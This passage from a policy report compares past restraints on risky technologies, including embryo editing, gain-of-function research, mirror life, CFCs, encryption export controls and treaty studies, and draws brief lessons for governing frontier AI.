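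Vermeer calls the episode a failure of governance, especially because other researchers knew about it and did not stop it. Michael Deem, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate in the United States, worked with him on the project. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018 and replied that he would rather not be kept informed. At least two other American scientists said they had advised He Jiankui against the idea beforehand. Peer pressure restrained Berg in 1971 because Pollack's objection quickly became common knowledge in the field. He Jiankui also heard objections, but only in private, and no institution had clearly told the people who knew about the project where they could report him.

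A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui in December 2019 to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. China then amended its criminal law so that implanting an edited or cloned embryo can carry up to seven years in prison. The verdict came after the gene-edited babies were born, and we do not know whether the threat of prison would have deterred him.

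In 2019, one group of scientists called for a worldwide moratorium, during which governments would voluntarily refuse to approve pregnancies with edited embryos, but other leading researchers thought this unnecessary. Vermeer notes that reports from national science academies and the World Health Organization later set out conditions and oversight measures without strictly recommending a moratorium. Many governments had gone further than a moratorium by prohibiting such pregnancies. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found prohibitions in 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies, including five that allowed exceptions.

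Private money is now a bigger problem for the norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos. In 2025 the American start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced that they would work towards editing embryos to prevent inherited disease, though both said they would begin with laboratory research. Since 2015 Congress has barred American regulators from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but a company could try to move to a more permissive country. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members have an interest in preventing a scandal over edited babies, which could damage ordinary gene therapy.

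### Reproductive cloning

Restrictions on human cloning have lasted longer. Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories not to attempt it. Dozens of countries now ban it by law. In Britain, placing a cloned embryo in a woman carries a prison sentence of up to ten years. The United States has no federal ban, although several states have their own. The 2005 United Nations declaration on human cloning is not binding.

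No one has ever shown that a cloned child was born, even in countries without a ban, so it is hard to give the laws all the credit. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists first cloned monkeys by the same basic method, 79 implanted embryos produced two surviving infants. Few parents want a clone, and infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm. Gene editing may appeal to more families because it could prevent inherited diseases, although most families with these diseases can already avoid passing them on by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one.

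### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The teams wanted to learn whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which mutations to watch for. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape or that somebody might copy the method.

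In January 2012 the two scientists and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work, which they later extended to about a year. The two teams had already finished the disputed experiments, and they published their results during the pause. The pause gave governments time to write rules, but the researchers decided when it would end. Critics remained unconvinced that the benefits justified the risk.

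The White House ordered the next pause in October 2014, after several accidents with anthrax and other germs at federal laboratories. It stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or easier to spread. The order affected 21 projects at first, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. Officials could only ask privately funded scientists to pause similar work.

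The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review proposals for research that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. The NIH and other funding agencies decided which proposals to send for review, and sent only three in the first five years. The definition of research that needed review also left room for mistakes, because it is hard to predict which experiments should be restricted. The NIH had judged in advance that work it was funding on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, did not need this review, but one altered virus then made mice sicker than the original did. The viruses in that experiment were too distantly related to the cause of Covid-19 to have started the pandemic.

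The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* traces a broader federal policy, which the Biden administration published in 2024, to the scientists' own pause. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order ended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in countries such as China and Iran and suspended such experiments elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Violators could lose federal research funding for up to five years. The NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer, including some on tuberculosis that critics said posed no pandemic risk. The administration then missed its September deadline for the new policy.

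Over thirteen years, control passed from the scientists to their funders and then to the White House, and the penalties grew heavier. None of these rules fully covered private or foreign laboratories. There is also disagreement about what is lost by restricting such experiments. Supporters say the experiments help with vaccines and early warning, while opponents reply that safer methods, such as studying weakened viruses, would supply most of the same knowledge.

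### Mirror life

Most biological molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, which differ like left and right gloves. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants almost unchecked.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of these dangers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe, including several who had tried to create mirror bacteria, now agree that nobody should. The benefits appear small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as longer-lasting drugs, without a living mirror cell. The field was also small and had little funding, as *Biological risk from the mirror world* points out, so few careers depended on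 it.

The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning believe no one is still trying to create mirror life, and that several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies* found that no major international non-governmental funder had yet adopted a formal rule. Both accounts may be right, since a funder can turn down such projects without a written policy. But an informal refusal is easier to reverse when the staff change.

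Scientists still disagree about which research to restrict. Research on mirror molecules continues, and the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reports. Ting Zhu, a Chinese molecular biologist who makes mirror molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that a mirror organism is far beyond present science. He and others consider a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature. A ban on making a complete mirror organism would have almost no effect on their work, but a ban on making its components could stop useful research, and regulators would have to decide at which step a collection of mirror parts becomes too close to a cell.

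### What made restraint easier

| | Who could do the work | Cost of abstaining | Control through funding | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small, close-knit field | Low, for seven months | Strong, but not used during the pause | Loss of reputation |
| Heritable gene editing | Many laboratories working with fertility clinics | Low for most families, higher for ambitious scientists and start-ups | Weak where money is private | Prison in some countries |
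| More dangerous pathogens | Few specialised laboratories | High for those laboratories, disputed for the public | Strong in the United States | Mainly loss of funding |
| Mirror life | Very few, and none can yet do it | Very low | Strong while the field depends on grants | No specific one in most countries |

Harsher penalties have not gone with better compliance. Biologists obeyed the 1974 pause without any formal penalty, while the clearest breach came in gene editing, where penalties are now the heaviest. This does not mean that penalties are useless, because governments tend to threaten prison where they expect trouble or have already had it. Compliance seems to depend more on how much scientists give up by abstaining and how many people are able to break the restriction, though four cases are too few to separate the two.

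Scientists kept the norm against editing embryos after He Jiankui broke it in an experiment that put three children and their descendants at risk. But if a mirror bacterium escaped, the harm might be irreversible, so every laboratory, including future ones, needs to keep the agreement not to create one.

Timing also helped. Berg told Grace that publicly funded scientists should settle such questions with the public before commercial interests get involved. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar would be harder to reach today, because fields are larger and competition is fiercer. Mirror life still meets Berg's condition, but gene editing is ceasing to meet it, and frontier AI no longer does because private companies dominate the field.

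## Commercial technologies: ozone-depleting chemicals and encryption

Biologists mostly paused their research before anyone was earning money from it. Governments that wanted to restrict chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in older refrigerators and spray cans, had to deal with companies that already sold them. American officials faced the same difficulty when they tried to limit the export of strong encryption. The CFC ban has eliminated nearly all production for the uses it covers, but the American government eventually removed most of the encryption controls.

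### The ozone warning and the first bans

CFCs are cheap, stable and non-toxic. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that this stability made them dangerous. The gases drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. One chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reaction does not use it up. Molina and Rowland proposed this before anyone had measured any loss of ozone.

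Efforts to limit CFCs first targeted spray cans. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and Oregon banned CFC sprays. The federal government banned most of them in 1978, and Sweden, Canada and Norway introduced similar bans around the same time. Shoppers gave up little, since other propellants and pump sprays worked well enough. But most European governments did not follow, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in sprays.

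In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. The Open University's *The agreement to protect the ozone layer* points out that they did so before anyone had evidence linking the hole to CFCs. Aircraft measurements supplied that evidence soon afterwards.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

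The treaty required richer countries to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve them by 1998. Poorer countries could wait ten years longer. Each government chose its own method, such as taxes, quotas or bans on particular products.

Trade restrictions made it costly for countries to stay out of the Montreal Protocol. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also restricted imports of goods containing the gases, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, a non-member had fewer places to buy CFCs or sell its products. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of these restrictions was central to the treaty's success. His theory is persuasive but hard to test, because almost every country joined and members rarely had to carry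 out the threat.

Poorer countries also wanted money. Industrialised countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, and India and China were unwilling to pay to fix a problem they had done little to cause. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries' extra costs of complying. *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) reports that the fund approved $150 million to close China's CFC production and $82 million to close India's. China spent $17 million of its share on a factory for a substitute. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, announced that members had agreed on $695 million for the fund for the next three years, almost half of it left over from earlier contributions.

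Finally, members can tighten the rules as they learn more. Expert panels review the science and the available alternatives at least every four years. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list, and the new schedule binds everyone without further ratification. Adding a chemical is harder, since each government must ratify the change. In 1990 members replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. The treaty now has 198 members.

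### DuPont and the search for substitutes

In the mid-1970s the American chemical company DuPont had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop making the gases if credible research showed a significant threat, but warned that related industries employed 200,000 Americans. In 1980 it helped organise a lobby against further regulation. It endorsed international limits in September 1986, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

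DuPont said it had followed the science. Its own scientists had concluded in 1986 that growing production would cause significant ozone loss, and it announced its exit in 1988, within days of a report that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. But the company had been reluctant until the last moment. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* quotes a letter that DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote in the month of the announcement, telling the Senate that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts.

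Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, and their price, after inflation, had not risen for more than a decade. Substitutes would be harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Customers would pay that only if they could no longer buy CFCs. DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and a treaty would at least bind its European rivals, who had gained from the aerosol ban. The two explanations are compatible, because new science made regulation likely and DuPont then had good commercial reasons to want it to be international.

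The claim that industry had already found substitutes, often made by people who think the ban was easy, is only partly true. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the main replacement in refrigerators and car air conditioners, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The company then cut off funding for its research on alternatives because nobody would buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were legal. When governments signed the treaty, HFC-134a existed only in laboratory quantities and had not completed its safety tests. In 1988, a panel of experts organised by the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that the biggest obstacle to selling substitutes was the absence of global limits on CFCs, and expected substitutes to take five to ten years to reach the market. The first two commercial factories for HFC-134a opened in 1990.

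Chemists had found the main substitute before the treaty, but companies built the factories to make it because of the treaty. Producers had expected HFC-134a to cost three to eight times as much as the CFC it replaced, but Seidel and colleagues found that by 2015 it cost slightly more than twice as much after inflation. Many users needed no new chemical. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or redesigned the process so that the boards did not need cleaning, and DuPont lost some of its most profitable business as a result. Recycling, lower emissions and different technologies of this kind replaced up to 85% of ozone-depleting substances. Few people could have known this in 1987, which is a reason not to treat an industry's early estimate of the cost of a ban as firm.

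### Results and remaining gaps

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. The treaty has also done well at protecting the ozone layer. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which emissions had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. That comparison is pessimistic, since some governments would surely have acted on their own, but even much slower growth would have done serious damage. The ozone hole still varies with the weather. In 2026 it was the largest in a decade, though ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes Newman's estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 level.

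HFCs, which were used as substitutes, do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to cut them too. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that little would escape and that demand would fall. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that this use instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. A study it describes estimates that about 3.6% of these chemicals now leaks, enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by roughly seven years.

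### Finding the illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 was mainly used to make insulating foam, and the treaty forbade almost all production from 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, but those leaks should have declined gradually. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that emissions had been rising since about 2013, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

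The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, so the gas was coming from the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 rose and fell together with other industrial gases in autumn air from eastern Asia. Researchers then used weather models to trace the polluted air that sometimes reached stations in South Korea and Japan from the mainland, and found that much of the increase came from eastern China. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that emissions there rose by about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40–60% of the worldwide increase. Researchers could not locate the rest because the study's stations did not cover South America, Africa or other parts of Asia.

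The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China stepped up inspections in late 2018 and 2019. Inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, far too little to explain the measured rise in emissions, but emissions soon fell. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues estimated in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021) that emissions fell by 26% in a year, to about 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before 2013. They attributed about 60% of the decline to eastern China, with a wide margin of error. The illegal production also left somewhere between 90,000 and 725,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11 in foam, which will leak out for decades.

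This was a success for monitoring, because scientists detected the breach from air samples without entering a factory. But detection took about five years, and the samples could not show who within a region was responsible. In November 2026, members discussed new monitoring stations and action on illegal trade but could not agree on either.

### Encryption as a munition

Before the 1970s, governments were almost the only users of encryption. In 1976 academics published public-key cryptography, a method that lets people communicate secretly without first exchanging a key in private. Online banking and shopping later relied on it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop government funding for encryption research. According to Vermeer, it also warned conference organisers that they might break arms-export law, which led to hearings in Congress.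 From 1979 the agency consulted academics instead, and they came to accept a limited security review. That consensus broke down as commercial demand grew and companies felt shut out of the decisions.

Because encryption counted as a munition, companies needed permission to export it, and in the early 1990s officials readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, meaning 40 ones and zeros. A spy who intercepts a message can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, the time needed to try them all would be:

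| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

Netscape sold its browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and 40-bit encryption abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the export version in eight days, using idle time on about 120 computers.

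By then, strong encryption was available abroad. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon spread overseas. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for illegally exporting a munition but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not restrict printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program legally.

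In 1993 the Clinton administration offered the Clipper chip as a compromise. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key to every chip, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought the chip, and foreign customers in particular had little reason to want a telephone whose calls American agencies could decrypt.

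Opponents also went to court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the Constitution. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. Another appeals court ruled similarly in 2000. Officials let the engineer Philip Karn export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code, and a judge dismissed his challenge.

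In 1996 a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The administration moved commercial encryption off the munitions list that year and raised the permitted key length in steps. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products of any strength to most countries after a technical review. Some restrictions remain, notably on exports to countries under sanctions. Pressure from business probably did more than the courts to change the policy, since the rulings were mixed and none came from the Supreme Court.

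American companies objected to limits on exporting strong encryption because foreign customers could buy it elsewhere. A 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Banks, hospitals and online shops needed secure connections, and an American seller limited to weak keys could lose the whole order to a foreign competitor.

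### What the encryption controls achieved

The controls did affect ordinary users, most of whom never change their software's default settings. For years, millions of people abroad used 40-bit browsers even though PGP was free. Vermeer adds that the controls also slowed the adoption of encryption within the United States. An intelligence agency that collects messages in bulk may have gained a great deal from this, even if terrorists and foreign governments could protect themselves. Outsiders cannot compare that gain with the costs because the agency's results are secret.

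Some of the harm appeared long after the rules changed, because many websites and browsers still supported the weak export settings. In 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK, in which someone intercepting a connection could trick both sides into using an export-grade key. Breaking such a key took hours and about $100 of rented computing. In 2023 researchers found a similar weakness in TETRA, a radio standard used by police and emergency services in many countries. One of its encryption methods, intended for wider export, reduced an 80-bit key to 32 bits, which an ordinary laptop can break in about a minute.

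### Why one control held and the other did not

Substitutes explain much of the difference. Spray cans, which had cheap alternatives, stopped using CFCs first, while asthma inhalers kept an exemption into the 2010s because companies had to develop and test new versions. The American government offered encryption users substitutes too, but short keys and the Clipper chip both lacked the secrecy that buyers were paying for.

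CFC production was also concentrated. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated it, so negotiators had only a few to win over. At first this concentration did not help, because it also made the industry effective at lobbying, and DuPont resisted wider regulation for a decade. It became an advantage once the largest producer expected to profit from the ban. American software companies, by contrast, expected only losses from export controls and kept fighting them. The technology itself did not require large producers. CFCs are simple to make, and 22 countries had plants in 1986, although those in richer countries made about 95% of the total. The later CFC-11 violations show how much harder enforcement becomes when production can take place in small, hidden factories.

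Even a small CFC factory needs raw materials, tanks and transport, which inspectors can find, and the gas eventually shows up in the atmosphere. Encryption software, by contrast, needs only a computer. The Clipper chip was partly an attempt to create a physical bottleneck by moving encryption into government-approved hardware, but it could not work while people were free to run other encryption software.

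Copying made each breach of the encryption controls permanent. Once PGP reached foreign computers, anyone who had it could copy it for others, and convicting Zimmermann would not have removed any of those copies. A company that sells illegal CFC-11, by contrast, must make more for each new customer, so closing its factory cuts off the supply. The ozone treaty could therefore work despite some cheating. Montzka and colleagues expect the illegal CFC-11 to do only limited damage to the ozone layer, provided that production does not resume.

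## Statistical studies of treaties and industry self-regulation

The histories so far each follow one technology. Political scientists have compared many countries that joined treaties with those that didn't, and business scholars have compared companies that joined voluntary industry codes with those that didn't. Self-selection can distort both comparisons, because the members chose to join.

### How self-selection misleads

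Suppose 200 states can join a treaty against some weapon, and the treaty changes no state's behaviour. Half have little interest in the weapon, and 10% of these will build it anyway. The other half are tempted, and 50% of them will build it. Most uninterested states join, because they give up nothing by doing so, while most tempted ones stay out.

| | Members | Members that build it | Non-members | Non-members that build it |
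|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest | 90 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Tempted | 10 | 5 | 90 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 14 | 100 | 46 |

Within each row, members and non-members build the weapon at the same rate, so comparing similar states correctly shows that the treaty had no effect. Someone who saw only the totals would think it had cut weapon-building by about 70%. In practice, governments hide which row they belong in, which makes it hard to compare similar states.

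Studies of companies can have the opposite bias, because a firm with a poor record may join a safety scheme to deflect criticism. In a hypothetical industry of 200 chemical firms, 100 are careful and have a 10% chance of a serious spill, while 100 are careless and have a 50% chance. If 90 careless firms and ten careful ones join a scheme that reduces each member's risk by a fifth, about 37% of members will have a spill, against 14% of non-members, so the scheme will look harmful even though it works.

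Political scientists have argued over whether treaties constrain states or merely screen for those that would comply anyway. Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that countries tended to accept the rule only once they were ready to comply, and that most of the apparent effect vanished when she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared closely matched countries and again found an effect. Kaplow (2015) argues that even treaties that only screen states can matter, because others can infer what a government wants from its pattern of memberships.

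### A review of 224 studies

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to combine all the statistical evidence on treaties in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Hoffman, a professor of global health and law, says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that over ten years his team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. His co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine. Those that did covered 53 treaties.

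The team sorted the treaties into six policy areas. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few seemed to do harm. The team found the worst results for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them. One of the largest reductions in child labour was associated with a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

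For the five weaker areas, the team also compared four treaty features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better. Poirier told Nautilus that members of very small treaties may feel more accountable, or may have been "already like-minded", which would again be self-selection.

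Unexpectedly, studies that measured change from the date of signing found the largest effects, those that used ratification found much smaller ones, and those that used the treaty's entry into force found none. Hoffman and his colleagues infer that successful treaties work mainly through socialisation, in which officials who negotiate together come to share expectations and then act on them, regardless of the later legal steps.

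### Support for both bans and norms

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence can cite the result on enforcement, and those who prefer norms can cite the result on timing, but the two results are compatible. Most treaties outside trade have weak penalties or none, so their entry into force changes little in practice. This does not show that a treaty with real penalties would fail. Neither result compares bans with moderation, because the team did not separate treaties that prohibited an activity from those that limited it.

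Both results also have other possible explanations. Governments may change course around the time they sign because they had already decided to, in which case the treaty did not cause the change. And states may accept penalties mainly where they expect to comply. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that compliance with most treaties is high because most treaties ask for little more than states would do anyway. They expected agreements that demand real sacrifice to need enforcement. If they were right, the case for enforcement is stronger for a ban on valuable AI than for an average treaty.

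The finding on oversight and transparency appears to contradict Wasil and colleagues, who judged strong verification essential. But oversight of a human rights treaty often means that a committee reads governments' reports on themselves, which is very different from counting missiles in a silo. Detection may also achieve little unless somebody punishes the violation, as the Syrian case suggests.

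The review's implications for weapons are less clear. Its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, gave environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as examples of the areas to compare, and did not mention security. Arms treaties are also hard to study statistically because there are few of them, some have only two members (which put them outside the review), and governments conceal violations. A finding of no measurable effect for security may therefore reflect only a lack of data.

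Another objection concerns how the team combined the studies. It converted each result to a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by the uncertainty of the estimate. This puts results on tariffs and torture on one scale, but it mixes the size of an effect with the amount of data behind it. Economists have trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries over many years, so a modest effect on trade can produce a high z-statistic, while a larger effect of an arms treaty might not be detected. Trade treaties may therefore score well partly because the data are better. They also have a built-in penalty, since a country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to do the same.

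### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced proliferation

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed self-selection into the Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Of 13 earlier statistical studies of the treaty, six had found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven had found mixed results or no clear relationship.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, explains why the earlier figures are hard to interpret. Some members never wanted a bomb, while others did but joined under pressure from allies or to get civilian technology, and were then hindered by inspections and the threat of sanctions. In other countries, a later government regretted joining but could not expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. The data do not show which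 members the treaty restrained, because every government has reason to claim that it never wanted the bomb.

Fuhrmann and Lupu used a method called matching. They first estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in a given year, based on its circumstances that year. They then paired members with non-members that looked very similar in their model. In the invented example above, this means comparing tempted members with tempted non-members. They estimated that the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, or about one-sixth as high.

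The effect is large, but matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden difference would have to be very strong to reverse their result, though a weaker one could still have exaggerated the effect. Historians also disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended. Because so few countries have built weapons, reclassifying a handful of cases can change a result. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer yet, but doubts that statistical studies can ever settle the question.

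This result is compatible with Hoffman's, because an average over a whole policy area can be close to zero even if one treaty in it works well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors, backed by powerful states willing to impose sanctions. The countries whose later governments regretted joining also suggest a reason to sign a ban early. A government with little interest in a technology gives up little by joining, but its promise may bind a successor that wants the technology badly.

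### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and the share with an unfavourable view of it rose from 40% to 58% over the 1980s. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Nash compared such codes across American industries and found that trade associations impose them only where the public already thinks an industry is untrustworthy or unsafe.

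*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for companies to work on reducing waste, for instance, but didn't specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress and sent the result to the association. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a company for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits agreements between competitors.

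Economists would expect two problems with such a scheme. Bad performers might join to hide among good ones (adverse selection), and members might adopt the codes on paper without following them (moral hazard). Other scholars thought that embarrassment before fellow executives, new professional values and shared technical advice could be enough to make the scheme work.

King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members of the programme, and these owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated each plant's expected emissions from its size and line of business,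 and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below that figure.

Larger, better-known and dirtier firms were more likely to join. Simply comparing members with non-members would therefore have been unfair to the programme, so King and Lenox measured how fast each firm improved. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but members cut theirs no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members did.

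King and Lenox do not claim to have proved that membership made firms worse. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for all the fixed characteristics of each firm or plant, though that test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, or already made the easy improvements. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' progress. They suggest that it may have helped indirectly, by turning public attention to the firms outside it.

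Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied a similar period, from 1988 to 2001, but corrected for self-selection differently. In 2013 they reported that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants. In a companion study they found that membership made accidents less likely, possibly because an explosion makes the news and harms every company in the industry, whereas slow pollution reductions at one plant attract little notice.

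By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified, an industry spokesman said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It then required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. Basta, writing in a chemical trade magazine, called the compulsory compliance and auditing remarkable. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. These are opinions about the new rules rather than measurements of their results. Certification confirms that a company follows set procedures, but it does not show that its emissions have fallen. The evidence that certification fixed Responsible Care is therefore weaker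 than the evidence that the original version failed.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American electricity companies faced a similar loss of trust after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect and grade each plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

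The reviews put pressure on companies partly because chief executives learned one another's grades, and a poor grade was embarrassing. In 1987, regulators closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's president and chairman soon left.

The institute also had the backing of a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox note that the institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry was also small, and since regulation limited competition among electricity companies, a careful operator was unlikely to lose customers to a careless one.

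Every American company that operated a nuclear power plant joined the institute, which removes self-selection but leaves no non-members for comparison, unlike in King and Lenox's study. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so plants would probably have become safer even without the institute. King and Lenox accept Rees's verdict that the institute succeeded, and suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people outside the industry who know enough to judge a company. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests on one success and one failure. The companies that build frontier AI are few, like the nuclear operators, but they compete much harder, so their voluntary commitments lack one of the conditions Rees thought important.

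### What averages leave out

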